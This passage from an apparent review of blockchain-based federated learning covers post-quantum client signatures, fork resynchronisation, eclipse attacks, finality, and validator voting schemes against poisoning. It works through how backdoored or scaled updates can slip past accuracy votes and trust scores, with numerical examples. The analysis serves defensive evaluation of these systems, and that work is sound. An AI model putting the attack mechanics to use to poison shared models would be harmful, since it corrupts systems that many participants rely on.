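PQS-BFL replaces the clients' signatures with ML-DSA-65, a scheme standardised by NIST whose security rests on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A client hashes its model, signs the hash and submits both to a smart contract, which checks the signature against the client's registered key. The model itself goes to the aggregator separately. Commey and Crosby compared ML-DSA-65 with ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves:

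| | ML-DSA-65 | ECDSA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sign | 0.65 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Time to verify | 0.53 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Signature size | 3,309 bytes | 71 bytes |
| Public key size | 1,952 bytes | 178 bytes |

The extra time hardly matters in federated learning, because verifying 30 clients' updates would take about 16 milliseconds, while a round with 30 clients took almost 15 seconds. Size matters more on a chain, because an ML-DSA-65 signature is about a hundred times as large as the 32-byte hash it protects. Signing had little effect on accuracy. In a test with three clients, accuracy was 99.19% with ML-DSA-65, 99.07% with ECDSA and 99.32% without signatures. All the clients in these experiments were honest.

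The times in the table come from ordinary software on a desktop computer. Ethereum had no standard built-in function for checking ML-DSA signatures, so Commey and Crosby estimated the cost of checking them in a contract and used a simulated chain on the same machine. PQS-BFL is therefore good evidence that clients can sign updates this way, but weaker evidence that a public chain could check the signatures. Commey and Crosby note that the chain may still use older signatures for its own transactions, which would leave the ledger vulnerable.

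That weakness became more urgent in December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, although the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026) infers from the accompanying official guidance, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a 256-bit curve to sign transactions. By contrast, NIST (2026) stated on 3 December, after assessing recent results from the AI company Anthropic, that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA.

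## Chain resynchronisation after disconnections and forks

Nodes can end up with different chains because some messages arrive late or never, even if every participant is admitted and every message carries a genuine signature. In VBFL and DBFL, each device computes the global model from its own copy of the chain, so devices with different chains also train different models. Chain resynchronisation brings them back to the same chain.

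### How nodes come to hold different chains

In the simplest case, a device loses its connection and misses some blocks. Its chain is then a shorter version of everyone else's, so it only has to add the missing blocks.

A fork is harder to repair because the node holds a block that the rest of the network has rejected. With proof of work, a fork occurs when a second miner finds a valid block before the first miner's block reaches it. Wilhelmi, Afraz and colleagues (2023), in *The Implications of Decentralization in Blockchained Federated Learning*, give the probability of this, which for $M$ equally fast miners is

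$$P_{\text{fork}} = 1 - e^{-\mu (M-1) T}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average number of blocks each miner finds per second, and $T$ is the number of seconds a block takes to reach the other miners. Suppose there are ten miners and a block takes two seconds to spread. If the network produces a block every ten seconds on average, each miner finds one every 100 seconds, and the fork probability is about 16%. It is 83% with a block every second and 3% with a block every minute. Blocks that contain whole models take longer to spread, which makes forks more likely.

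VBFL's chain can fork even though its miners don't race to produce blocks. Each miner waits for the others' candidate blocks and accepts the one from the miner with the most stake. Chen and colleagues note that in practice miners need a time limit on this wait. If the highest-stake miner's block reaches one miner in time and another too late, the two will accept different blocks, which may contain different updates and votes.

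On a payment chain, a short fork mainly delays confirmation, since a payment left out of the winning branch can usually go into a later block. In federated learning, clients start training from whichever block they have, so a fork makes some of them apply the wrong global model, as Kim and colleagues recognised. In BlockFL, miners tell each other whether a fork has occurred, and if it has, the whole round restarts, including the local training. A round takes 1.2 attempts on average when the fork probability is 16%, and about six when it is 83%.

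### The steps of resynchronisation

Other designs let the fork happen and repair it afterwards. A node that has fallen behind or followed a losing branch generally does the following:

1. It asks its peers for their latest blocks and uses the consensus rule to identify the agreed chain. With proof of work, this is the chain that took the most work to build.
2. It finds the last block that its own chain shares with the agreed one and downloads every later block.
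3. It checks the hashes that link these blocks and the signatures on them.
4. It discards any blocks of its own that came after the shared one.
5. It recomputes the global model and everyone's stakes from the new blocks.

The node can compute the current global model from the latest block alone if blocks hold complete parameters. If they hold changes to the model, the node has to start from the model at the last shared block and apply each later block in order. In either case, the node needs every missing block to update stakes, because each block adds rewards to a running total.

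Accurate stakes matter for consensus as well as payment. The University of Illinois' *ECE 598 PV course notes12* explain that proof of stake relies on all honest nodes reading the same stakes from the confirmed ledger. Nodes on different branches may have recorded different rewards and so disagree about which miner should win the next round, which can cause another fork.

### A fork that lasts one round

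Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, train and mine on a chain and adopt its longest branch. They agree up to block 10, at which point one parameter of the global model is 0.50 and each node has a stake of 100. The only reward is 10, which a node earns each time its update enters the chain. Each update contains the complete parameter, and all updates have equal weight.

In round 11, A's update is 0.52, B's is 0.54 and C's is 0.62. The connection between A and C is slow, so neither receives the other's update in time. A and C then produce blocks at almost the same moment. A's block contains the updates from A and B, while C's contains those from B and C. B receives A's block first and accepts it.

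In round 12, B produces the next block on top of A's, containing an update of 0.55 from A and one of 0.57 from B. When this block reaches C, its previous hash does not match the hash of C's own block 11. C downloads A's block 11, checks both blocks, discards its own block 11 and recomputes the model and the stakes.

| | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Model after round 11 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Stakes of A, B and C after round 11 | 110, 110, 100 | 100, 110, 110 |
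| Model after round 12 and resynchronisation | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Stakes of A, B and C after resynchronisation | 120, 120, 100 | 120, 120, 100 |

C has lost the reward it appeared to have earned, and its update of 0.62 no longer affects the model. If C had already begun training for round 12, it started from the 0.58 model, which is no longer part of the agreed history.

Some designs allow this work to be reused. *BagChain* (2025) lets a miner use models from a losing fork if they were trained for the same task, are not duplicates and reach a minimum level of performance. BagChain combines separate models into an ensemble, so they don't need a common starting point. Reusing C's second update in federated averaging would be riskier, because averaging works best when clients start from the same model. A minimum accuracy requirement would also do little to exclude backdoored models, which usually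 perform well on clean data.

### DBFL's rules for disconnections

In DBFL, a participant that loses its connection gets the missing blocks from other participants when it returns. Whether it receives stake for the round depends on when it dropped out. Li, Qin and Luo give four rules:

| What happens | How the participant catches up | Stake for the round |
|---|---|---|
| It drops out before local training | Fetches the lost blocks and aggregates them | None |
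| It drops out during local training | The same, once it is back online | None |
| It drops out after local training | The same, once it is back online | Receives it |
| Its miner goes offline | Treated as if it had dropped out before training | None |

The first three rules reward participants for finished work and let everyone rejoin. Under the fourth, however, a participant can complete its training and still earn nothing if its miner fails. An attacker who knocks a miner offline could therefore deprive all the participants connected to it of a round's stake. The loss would also affect later rounds, because DBFL counts past stake when choosing the winning miner.

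Other nodes cannot directly observe whether a participant disconnected just before or just after it finished training. Li, Qin and Luo do not specify a test for this, though the obvious one is whether the participant's signed update reached the miner. They also do not explain which blocks a returning participant should fetch if its peers are on different branches.

### Resynchronisation in the VBFL and DBFL experiments

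Neither project's published results show how well resynchronisation works. Li, Qin and Luo describe DBFL's resynchronisation as a simulation. In their backdoor experiments, they set the probability that a node was online to 100% and let nodes wait indefinitely for messages, so no node had to catch up. They say testing DBFL in a real distributed system would require better resynchronisation algorithms.

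Chen and colleagues also built resynchronisation and a simulated fork into VBFL, but acknowledge that their experiments do not effectively show these features. Their miners waited indefinitely for each other's blocks, which removed the main cause of forks.

According to a copy of the instructions for the *VBFL* code, the models stored in the blocks gradually fill the graphics processor's memory. As a temporary solution, one setting deletes the transactions in the last block, and the sample command for the main test with malicious devices includes it. According to the same instructions, this setting also turns off resynchronisation, because a returning device would download blocks without updates and could not recompute the model.

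The published accuracy figures may not have depended on this setting. According to the instructions, the results came from a larger processor that could usually complete 100 rounds with 20 devices. With unlimited waiting and every transaction recorded, resynchronisation would have had nothing to repair. But the sample command runs VBFL without the ability to recover from a fork. For experiments with forks, the instructions recommend an ordinary processor with plenty of memory.

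### Catching up without the full history

A node that deletes old updates saves memory, but it can no longer help others replay the chain. *TITAN-FedAnil+* (Hadi, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to resynchronise nodes without replaying earlier rounds. The miner of each block signs a hash of the new global model together with the hash of the previous block. A returning node downloads the latest model, checks the signature and adopts the model. In one test, new nodes caught up in 2.1 seconds, compared with more than 150 seconds for replaying the history.

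A node that replays the updates can detect whether a miner averaged them incorrectly. The shortcut removes this check, because the signature only identifies the miner that approved the result. Hadi and colleagues assume that most miners are honest. The signature also doesn't show whether a model is the latest one, so a returning node still needs at least one honest peer to inform it of newer blocks.

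The paper's experiments give some idea of how badly forks can disrupt a system. With 20 nodes, four of them malicious, the older baseline design stopped at round 3, stuck in repeated forks and out of memory. In the paper's own design, making the proof-of-work puzzle easier led to more forks and made accuracy fluctuate. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives two accuracies, 44.56% and 65.71%, for the same five-node test.

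### How much forks reduce accuracy

The most detailed evidence comes from simulations by Wilhelmi and colleagues, who combined a blockchain simulator with real model training. They distinguished two problems. A model is inconsistent if clients train on different branches, and it is stale if newer models have appeared by the time an update based on it enters a block.

Each simulation ran for 200 blocks, with ten proof-of-work miners and 10, 50 or 100 clients. The average time between blocks was 1, 10 or 60 seconds, and the links between miners carried 1 or 100 megabits per second. Clients took the latest model from their nearest miner, trained it and submitted the result, with no fixed rounds. Miners averaged up to ten updates in each block. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10).

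Wilhelmi and colleagues measured the effect of forks by comparing slow links with fast ones, keeping the other settings the same. Accuracy fell most with photographs and 100 clients, where the fork probability reached about 80%. The paper reports this loss as up to 35% in its abstract, 30% in its results and 34% in its conclusion. Longer intervals between blocks reduced the damage. An interval of ten seconds was a good compromise for digits, but the larger photograph model needed 60 seconds to keep the loss below 5%.

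Staleness did much less harm. With fast links and few forks, intervals of 10 and 60 seconds gave very similar accuracy, even though the updates were much older at 60 seconds. Wilhelmi and colleagues conclude that systems should keep old updates, but warn that this may not hold where the data change over time.

The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of forks, because slow links also delay updates on their way to the miners. The worst losses came from blockchains that produced blocks faster than the network could spread them. An earlier version of the study, *On the Decentralization of Blockchain-enabled Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2022), found that forks made training slower and less stable but barely changed the final accuracy. So forks can be very damaging, but allowing enough time between blocks can avoid most of the loss.

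Missing updates also seem to matter more for complex models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wait or Not to Wait*, ran federated learning on a private Ethereum network and let participants aggregate before all updates had arrived. This worked for a simple model, but a more complex model needed more of the updates to reach high accuracy. All this evidence concerns honest clients, so it does not show how forks affect a defence against poisoning.

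### A returning node inherits the backdoor

Resynchronisation gives a node the same history as its peers, whether or not that history contains a poisoned update. In the example with three nodes, if A had trained a backdoored model in round 11 and sent 1.06 instead of 0.52, the average in A's block would be 0.80. C, on the other branch, would still have a clean model at 0.58. Once B extended A's branch, C would discard its clean model and adopt one derived from A's backdoored model.

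Resynchronisation removes a poisoned update if it is on the losing branch of a fork, but the consensus rule chooses between branches by work or stake, not by whether their updates contain a backdoor. Deliberately rolling back a poisoned model requires a separate procedure that first identifies the poisoning.

A returning node's protection depends on where the system's defences operate. In VBFL, the node uses the votes already recorded in each block. It cannot repeat the validators' tests, which used their private data, so it accepts any mistakes they made. In DBFL, the node applies the robust learning rate itself as it recomputes the model, which gives it the same protection as a participant that stayed online and used the same rule. In TITAN-FedAnil+, the node receives only the finished, signed model, so it has no updates to filter.

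### Misleading an isolated node

In an eclipse attack, an attacker who controls all of a node's connections can choose which chain the node receives. The attacker can withhold new blocks, so that the node keeps training an old model and its updates never reach the other miners.

The attacker may also be able to supply false blocks. A VBFL miner compares its candidate block with those it receives and accepts the one from the miner with the most stake. If it receives blocks only from the attacker, it will accept the attacker's block whenever the attacker has more stake than it does, even if other miners have far more. If the miner keeps its own block, that block contains only the updates and votes that the attacker let through. In both cases, the attacker's devices can provide validly signed votes for a backdoored update, which then enters the victim's model. A new device is especially exposed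 when VBFL runs without a fixed list of members, because it gets its list of peers from another device, which may be malicious and name only the attacker's devices.

*Wireless Network Intelligence at the Edge* (2018) points out that a malfunctioning miner in BlockFL distorts only the models of the devices connected to it, and that those devices can recover by training with devices whose miners work normally. BlockFL devices also choose a new miner at random each round, so they are unlikely to stay with a bad one for long. This does not help a device if the attacker controls its whole connection to the network.

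*PoS Is Trusted*, documentation from the blockchain project Canopy Network, explains that a proof-of-stake chain itself determines which fork is correct, so a node catching up after a disconnection has no independent measure, such as work, to check against. An attacker could show the node a false history in which the attacker holds most of the stake. The usual protection is to get the hash of a recent block from a trusted source outside the network. For example, hospitals that share a chain could confirm the hash by telephone.

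### Exploiting a fork

A malicious miner can also cause a fork on purpose by sending one block to some nodes and a different block to others. Honest clients on the losing branch then waste their training, and the attacker gains influence over the winning branch.

In the earlier example with ten clients, nine honest ones sent 0.50 and an attacker sent 0.80 without scaling, which moved the average to 0.53. If a fork excludes four of the honest clients, the average on the winning branch becomes (5 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 6 = 0.55. To replace the model completely, the attacker has to multiply its change by six instead of ten, which makes its update less conspicuous. Losing honest updates could also turn a malicious minority into a majority and defeat rules such as the median. The VBFL and DBFL experiments did not include such attacks, and Wilhelmi and colleagues simulated only accidental forks.

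### How finality helps

A block is final once the protocol guarantees that honest nodes will never replace it. Proof of work does not provide this guarantee. As *Proof-of-Data* (2025) explains, the probability of lasting agreement rises over time but never reaches one. Bitcoin users therefore wait for up to six confirmations before they treat a payment as secure. This wait is difficult in federated learning because each block normally contains updates that clients trained from the block before. If every client waited for several later blocks before training, the miners would have no updates to put in those blocks.

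Systems with a known set of members can make each block final immediately. Rangwala and colleagues describe a version of practical Byzantine fault tolerance for federated learning, in which a committee votes on each block before it joins the chain. Such protocols usually work as long as fewer than one third of the voting nodes are malicious. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026) proves a similar result for its own protocol, which requires approval from more than two thirds of the nodes.

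With ten nodes, approval takes seven votes, and at most three nodes may be malicious. Any two groups of seven share at least four nodes, so at least one honest node belongs to both. Since honest nodes do not approve conflicting results, two such results cannot both pass. The seven-vote threshold also protects an isolated node that knows who the members are. An attacker with three votes can hide new blocks from it but cannot produce a false block with seven valid votes. If four of the ten nodes go offline, however, the other six cannot approve anything, and the chain stops until one returns.

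*DFL* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives up global agreement, so nodes never have to resolve a fork in a shared chain. Each node keeps its own chain, which records how neighbouring nodes rated its models, and averages the models it receives without waiting for a block. However, the nodes also don't share a single global model. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier for attackers to hide, and they add a reputation system to compensate.

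*Proof-of-Data* lets nodes train asynchronously on partial results and requires finality only for the periodic accounting of each node's contributions. This fits the finding that old updates do little harm, while disagreement about stakes can change who controls the next block.

Finality guarantees that a block will stay on the chain, whatever it contains. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* states that its results do not establish that the updates are valid or that nodes will have identical models. If a final block contains a poisoned update, a later fork cannot remove it, so nodes need to examine updates before they approve the block.

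## Voting on updates before they enter the model

The protection VBFL's vote on updates gives depends on how each validator decides. A validator has its own data but not the worker's, and it cannot trust any accuracy figure the worker reports.

### VBFL's two accuracy tests

Chen and colleagues first had each validator use its own test data to compare the accuracy of the previous round's global model with that of the model it had just received. They expected tampering to cause a steep drop in accuracy, but none of the limits they tried for the drop, including 1, 10 and 20 percentage points, separated the noisy updates from the honest ones.

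To find out why, they ran plain federated averaging with 20 honest devices and tracked one device's accuracy through each round. Accuracy peaked whenever the device received a new global model, then fell sharply after one pass (epoch) of training on its own data. The global model combines what all the devices have learned, but each new update is skewed towards one device's small share of the images, so honest updates failed the test too.

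Their second test allows for this fall. The validator trains the global model on its own data for one epoch, then compares the result with the received model:

$$d = A_v(\text{validator's own model}) - A_v(\text{received model})$$

Here $A_v$ is accuracy on the validator's test data. If $d$ is greater than 0.08, the validator votes against the update. Suppose the validator's own model is 90% accurate. If a received model is 92% accurate, $d = -0.02$ and the validator votes for it. If a noisy model is 40% accurate, $d = 0.50$ and the validator votes against it.

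Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.08 from the logs of 30 rounds in which they knew which devices were malicious. They plotted $d$ for every pair of validator and worker, and most of the malicious updates lay above 0.08. They acknowledge that real validators could not do this. A validator might instead learn a threshold from its own past rounds as a worker, but they left that idea to future work. The main experiment used the same attack, data and number of devices as those 30 rounds, so it measured how well the vote works when someone has already found a suitable threshold.

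### What the VBFL experiment found

As in the test without attackers, each round had 12 workers, five validators and three miners. The 20 devices held equal, randomly chosen shares of the MNIST digits, and three of them were malicious. When a malicious device was a worker, it trained normally and then added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to its parameters. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration three times for 100 rounds.

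VBFL reached 87% accuracy under this attack, 7.4 times that of plain federated learning but still about ten points below a system without malicious devices. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the model never properly learning the 15% of the training data that the malicious devices held. This explanation is doubtful because the data was divided at random, so the other 17 devices had plenty of similar digits. Another possible cause is that the vote rejected some honest updates or let some noisy ones through.

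In another configuration, malicious devices reversed their votes whenever they served as validators. Accuracy hardly changed, but three malicious devices could not have done much harm this way, because it takes three of the five validators to pass a noisy update against the honest votes. If all three were validators, which happens in about 0.9% of rounds under random assignment, none of them would be a worker submitting a noisy update. If two were validators and one was a worker, the three honest validators could still outvote the other two, provided that none of them made a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that voting tolerates a small minority of malicious devices, but it does not show what happens when malicious validators are common.

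*PoCQ* re-tested VBFL in 2026 on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images, with four of 20 devices malicious. With IID data and the published threshold, VBFL excluded 40% of honest updates without an attack and between 32% and 43% under various attacks. It caught none of the updates with Gaussian noise.

The failure to catch noise is hard to interpret. The noise in the re-test was apparently far weaker, with a scale of 0.004 compared with a standard deviation of 1 in VBFL's own experiment, and it lowered an undefended model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. *PoCQ* also says that VBFL's validators absorbed the noise by retraining each model they received, but in Chen and colleagues' algorithm, validators retrain only the global model and test the received one as it is. The high rate of false rejections still suggests that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

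### Why a backdoor can pass an accuracy vote

Noise as strong as that in VBFL's experiment damages performance on almost every input, so a validator can detect it with any reasonable test set. A backdoor, however, barely affects clean accuracy. Suppose a backdoored model classifies 92% of clean images correctly and gives the attacker's label to 95% of images with the trigger. The validator has no images with the trigger, so it measures 92%, calculates $d = -0.02$ and votes in favour, as it did for the honest update above.

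Adding validators would not help, because voting can correct a mistake that only a few validators make, but here every honest validator lacks the same evidence. The threshold also allows a backdoored model to pass even if it is up to eight points less accurate than the validator's own.

An accuracy vote may stop an attacker who scales up an update to replace the global model in one round. In the earlier example, the attacker sent 3.50 for a parameter so that the average would be 0.80. The validator tests the attacker's model before averaging, and a network whose parameters all overshoot this far would probably misclassify many clean images. The attacker would then be left with slower methods, such as sending unscaled backdoored updates over many rounds. Chen and colleagues tested neither kind of backdoor attack.

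### FedBlock: comparing the last layer

Verifiers in FedBlock look for signs of backdoor training in the update itself. They examine the network's last layer, which turns the features that earlier layers have extracted into a score for each class. Nguyen and colleagues reason that clients training on the same backdoor will change this layer in similar ways, while honest clients with non-IID data will differ from one another, at least in early rounds. Each verifier applies two filters to the clients it is checking:

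- **Similarity.** The verifier measures how far each client's last layer departs from the group's average in the direction of the group's average change. It flags every client above the median.
- **Clustering.** The verifier adds up the changes to the last layer separately for each class and uses the totals to divide the clients into two clusters. It flags the cluster that contains the client with the lowest trust score.

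A client scores 0 if both filters flag it, ½ if only one does and 1 if neither does. The clustering filter matters most in later rounds, when honest clients' updates have become similar and the similarity filter is less reliable.

Both filters flag clients even when nobody is attacking, because about half of any group lies above the median and the clustering filter always treats one of its two clusters as malicious. Honest clients therefore routinely lose some trust. In the main tests, verifiers identified all the malicious clients but recognised only 74–81% of honest ones on CIFAR-10 and 83–84% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

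Those tests ran for 500 rounds with a quarter of the clients malicious. In each round, 15 verifiers scored seven of 30 clients each, chosen at random. A client therefore received 3.5 scores on average, but in about 44% of rounds at least one client would receive none. The attackers used edge-case backdoors, which rely on rare natural inputs instead of a pasted trigger. In one variant they also kept their models close to the global model, and in another they combined this with model replacement.

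Backdoor accuracy was between 1.0% and 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and between 6% and 8% on EMNIST. Clean accuracy was about 84% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on EMNIST. For comparison, FedGrad, a defence for ordinary federated learning that also inspects the last layer but runs on a central server, limited backdoor accuracy to 1.0–2.8% on CIFAR-10 and 7–8% on EMNIST. Since FedGrad did about as well without a blockchain, the protection most likely comes from the last-layer comparison. Spreading that comparison over several verifiers made each round at least three times faster.

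### A client that behaves and then attacks

The trust score that weights a client's model is the average of its verification scores, which the contract updates with each new score, $s_i$:

$$S_i \leftarrow \frac{(t_i - 1)\,S_i + s_i}{t_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of scores the client has received, including the new one. Suppose a client behaves well in nine checks, scoring 1 each time, and then submits a backdoored model that the verifier correctly scores 0. The client's trust score becomes (9 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.9, and the contract includes the backdoored model at 90% of normal weight.

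In the example with nine honest clients at 0.50 and an attacker at 3.50, this weight gives an average of (9 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 3.50) / 9.9, or about 0.77, compared with 0.80 without any defence. The attacker can bring the average back to 0.80 by multiplying its change by 11 instead of 10. A longer record of good behaviour helps the attacker even more, since a client with 99 good scores would still have a weight of 0.99 after its first detected attack.

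This matters because model replacement can plant a backdoor in a single round. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of attackers, the amount of poisoned data and how unevenly the data was distributed, but not the timing of the attack. The contract could fix the weakness by excluding any model whose latest score is 0, whatever the client's history, but it would then also exclude honest models that verifiers misjudge.

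### When verifiers lie

Nguyen and colleagues also tested dishonest verifiers that submitted either random scores or reversed ones, with 0 and 1 swapped. The table shows backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Who verifies | Random scores | Reversed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, none dishonest | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Anyone, 10% dishonest | 17.9% | 58.2% |
| Anyone, 20% dishonest | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| Anyone, 30% dishonest | 64.3% | 76.5% |
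| Only clients with trust above ½ | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 82% and 85% throughout, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The results also confirm that the attack was effective and that the scoring had been limiting it.

A small dishonest minority probably does so much damage for two reasons. Trust is an average of scores, so every false score raises an attacker's weight or lowers an honest client's. The clustering filter also uses trust scores to decide which cluster is malicious, so false scores can lead honest verifiers to flag the wrong clients.

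In experiments that restricted verification to clients with trust above ½, backdoor accuracy was at most 6.6% across both datasets and all three attacks. But new clients start with full trust, so they can verify updates before anyone has checked them. The client with nine good scores would also remain eligible after eight detected attacks, when its trust would be 9/17, or about 0.53. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming most verifiers are honest is not enough for FedBlock if anyone can verify, and they leave detecting malicious verifiers to future work.

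### Committee consensus

Taking the median of several scores can limit the influence of a lying verifier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, which describes BFLC, a system that runs on a permissioned chain. In each round, a small committee stops training and judges the other nodes' updates. Each member measures an update's accuracy on its own data, and the median becomes the update's official score. If five members report 88%, 90%, 91%, 10% and 12%, the score is 88%, so the two falsely low reports have little effect.

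The committee puts acceptable updates on the chain and, once there are enough, combines them into a new global model. The nodes whose updates scored highest then form the next committee. Li and colleagues argue that this protects the system indefinitely if the first committee has an honest majority. That committee would give malicious updates low scores, so their senders would never win seats, and the next committee would be honest as well.

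That argument assumes that malicious updates are less accurate, but a client with a backdoored model can score well on clean data and win a seat through that score. Li and colleagues do consider attackers that pose as normal nodes until they hold half the seats. They calculate that with 1,000 participants, attackers are likely to reach that share only when more than half of all nodes are malicious.

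Smaller committees are less safe. The attack experiments used about 90 active nodes per round and a committee of about 18. If 40% of the active nodes were malicious but performed as well as the rest, a random draw would give them a majority of the committee about 11% of the time. The committee changes every round, so the attackers would probably not wait long for a majority. They could then give their allies the highest scores and so choose the next committee too.

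The BFLC experiments used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits divided by writer, with 900 simulated devices and non-IID data. Without attackers, BFLC reached 89.3–90.0% accuracy, slightly below the 90.0–90.4% of ordinary federated learning. In the attack, malicious nodes added Gaussian noise to their updates, and malicious committee members gave those updates scores of 90–100%. BFLC tolerated a larger share of malicious nodes than either plain averaging or the coordinate-wise median. According to Chen and colleagues, it reached 90% accuracy with half the nodes malicious, though they criticise the paper for not explaining its validation method in detail. Like VBFL's experiment, this one tested only noise, but it also included collusion between clients and committee members.

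Hadi and colleagues replace the committee with a group of reputable companies, which cluster the updates and keep outliers out of the block. This avoids electing a committee, but participants have to trust the companies. The clustering works against backdoors only if the backdoored updates stand out from the rest.

### BlockDFL: selecting updates, then voting on the result

Qin, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *BlockDFL*, split the checking between two groups. Aggregators choose which clients' updates to combine, and verifiers vote on the combinations. The hash of the previous block determines who does what, and participants with more stake are more likely to receive these roles. In the main experiments there were 50 participants, including eight aggregators and seven verifiers, and a round went as follows:

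1. Each aggregator samples 15 updates, favouring those from participants with more stake.
2. It tests each one on part of its own training data and discards the less accurate half.
3. It picks five of the remaining updates, with a slight preference for more accurate ones, and averages them into a candidate global update.
4. Each verifier compares the eight candidates using Krum, a method that adds up the squared distances from one candidate to its nearest neighbours. It votes for a candidate only if that candidate has a lower total than at least two thirds of them.
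5. A candidate enters the chain if more than two thirds of the verifiers, here at least five of the seven, vote for it. If no candidate succeeds, the block is empty and the model stays the same.

Ranking the updates avoids having to choose a threshold such as VBFL's 0.08. Verifiers with the same candidate updates also get the same result from Krum, which makes it easier for them to agree. Other participants cannot repeat an aggregator's accuracy test because it depends on the aggregator's private data.

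In the experiments, malicious participants labelled ones as sevens in their MNIST training data, and cats as dogs and deer as horses in their CIFAR-10 training data. As aggregators, they combined the least accurate updates, and as verifiers, they voted the opposite way from an honest verifier. Qin and colleagues tested both IID and non-IID data, with up to 60% of participants malicious, and ran each case five times.

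On IID data without attackers, BlockDFL was about as accurate as ordinary federated learning (99.29% vs. 99.28% on MNIST and 87.41% vs. 87.84% on CIFAR-10). Its accuracy remained fairly steady with up to 40% of participants malicious. Very few accepted global updates contained a poisoned contribution, though the share was slightly higher on non-IID CIFAR-10. Biscotti, an earlier blockchain design that applies Krum directly to clients' updates, withstood 30% malicious participants on MNIST but less than 20% on CIFAR-10.

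A tolerance of 40% is surprising because voting protocols of this type usually fail once a third of the voters are malicious. BlockDFL can exceed that limit because honest participants win more often and earn more stake, which makes them more likely to become verifiers later. If 20 of 50 participants are malicious and all have equal stake, as at the start of training, honest verifiers can be expected to hold at least five of the seven positions in about 41% of rounds, and malicious verifiers in about 8%. In the remaining rounds, neither side can force a decision. Qin and colleagues observed that the malicious participants' share of stake declined in this way.

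The protection thus takes time to develop. The reported figures cover only the last fifth of the rounds, and poisoned updates had a better chance of entering the model before then. The attack was also easier to detect with an accuracy test than a backdoor would be, because a model that confuses ones with sevens makes mistakes on ordinary digits, which every aggregator has in its data. BlockDFL's results are strong evidence that it resists this kind of label flipping, but they do not show that its aggregators would recognise a model that fails only when a trigger is present.

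### PoCQ: votes that others can check

Dishonest judgements are hard to prove in VBFL, BFLC and BlockDFL because the test data is private, and an honest test on unusual data might have produced the same result. *PoCQ* addresses this by basing votes on measurements that others can repeat.

Before anyone reveals an update, each worker publishes a hash of its update and the size of the change to each of the model's weight matrices. The network in the experiments had about 1.66 million parameters and four weight matrices, so each worker published four sizes. Committing first prevents an attacker from adjusting its update to fit the honest ones from the same round. Each worker then sends its full update to four to six validators, which are selected using the hash of the previous block.

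A validator compares the update's size and direction with those of the other updates it holds. To check size, it divides each of the four published sizes by the median for the other updates and flags any ratio above 2.5 or below 0.1. It votes against the update if there are two or more flags. It also checks direction because an attacker can reverse every change without altering its size. The validator calculates the cosine of the angle between the update and the median of the others, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one, and votes against the update if the cosine is below −0.1.

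Each validator signs and publishes its vote along with the ratios and the cosine. Any node can recompute the ratios from the public sizes and expose a false vote, and the system then permanently removes the validator that cast it. Checking the cosine requires the updates themselves, so a worker whose update was rejected can demand that the validator disclose them. Honest workers may fail these checks if their data is unusual, so the system only temporarily suspends a node with a record of rejected updates.

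The experiments used 20 nodes and the PathMNIST dataset. To test collusion, three, six or nine validators voted against every update they received. The system removed all the colluding validators and no honest nodes, and accuracy was between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack. Up to 45% of the validators lied, which makes this a much harder test of false votes than VBFL's.

False votes in favour of an update are harder to deal with, because only a worker whose update was rejected can challenge a vote, and only the vote on its own update. If a validator publishes a false cosine to approve an accomplice's update, neither of them has a reason to complain, and no one else may demand the evidence. The other validators can still outvote it, but only if they are in the majority. The experiments did not include this kind of collusion.

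The table shows what share of malicious updates PoCQ kept out of the model when four of the 20 nodes were malicious.

| Attack | Method | Non-IID data | IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise | 93% | 100% |
| Sign flipping | Reverses the update | 91% | 77% |
| Fang | Optimises the update against an assumed defence | 8% | 20% |
| Min-Max | Moves as far as possible without being farther from honest updates than they are from each other | 5% | 6% |
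| LIE ("a little is enough") | Stays within the normal spread of honest updates | 0% | 2% |

PoCQ excluded less than 5% of honest updates in every case, far fewer than VBFL did with IID data. The three attacks it mostly missed rely on knowing the honest updates, which PoCQ's commitments would normally hide. The experiment revealed them to the attackers as a deliberate worst case. With only four attackers, these attacks did little harm. Under LIE, for example, undefended averaging reached 77.0% accuracy on non-IID data and PoCQ reached 76.7%. Sign flipping reduced undefended averaging to 67.9%, while PoCQ stayed at 77.2%.

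PoCQ depends on an honest majority because its validators compare updates with a median. With eight of 20 nodes flipping signs, accuracy was still 77.6%. With ten, it fell to 13.2%, and the system rejected 96% of honest updates because the reversed direction had become the norm. Poisoners can also move closer to a majority when the system excludes other nodes. In a test that combined six lying validators with four nodes using the Fang attack, the system removed the six validators and suspended four honest nodes. This left the four poisoners among ten active nodes, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

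*PoCQ* did not test backdoors, but its LIE results suggest that they could be hard to detect. LIE updates aligned more closely with the common direction than honest updates did, with an average cosine of 0.69 compared with 0.23. A backdoored update that resembles honest ones in size and direction would pass both checks, even if every validator published truthful evidence for its vote.

### Auditing behaviour after the vote

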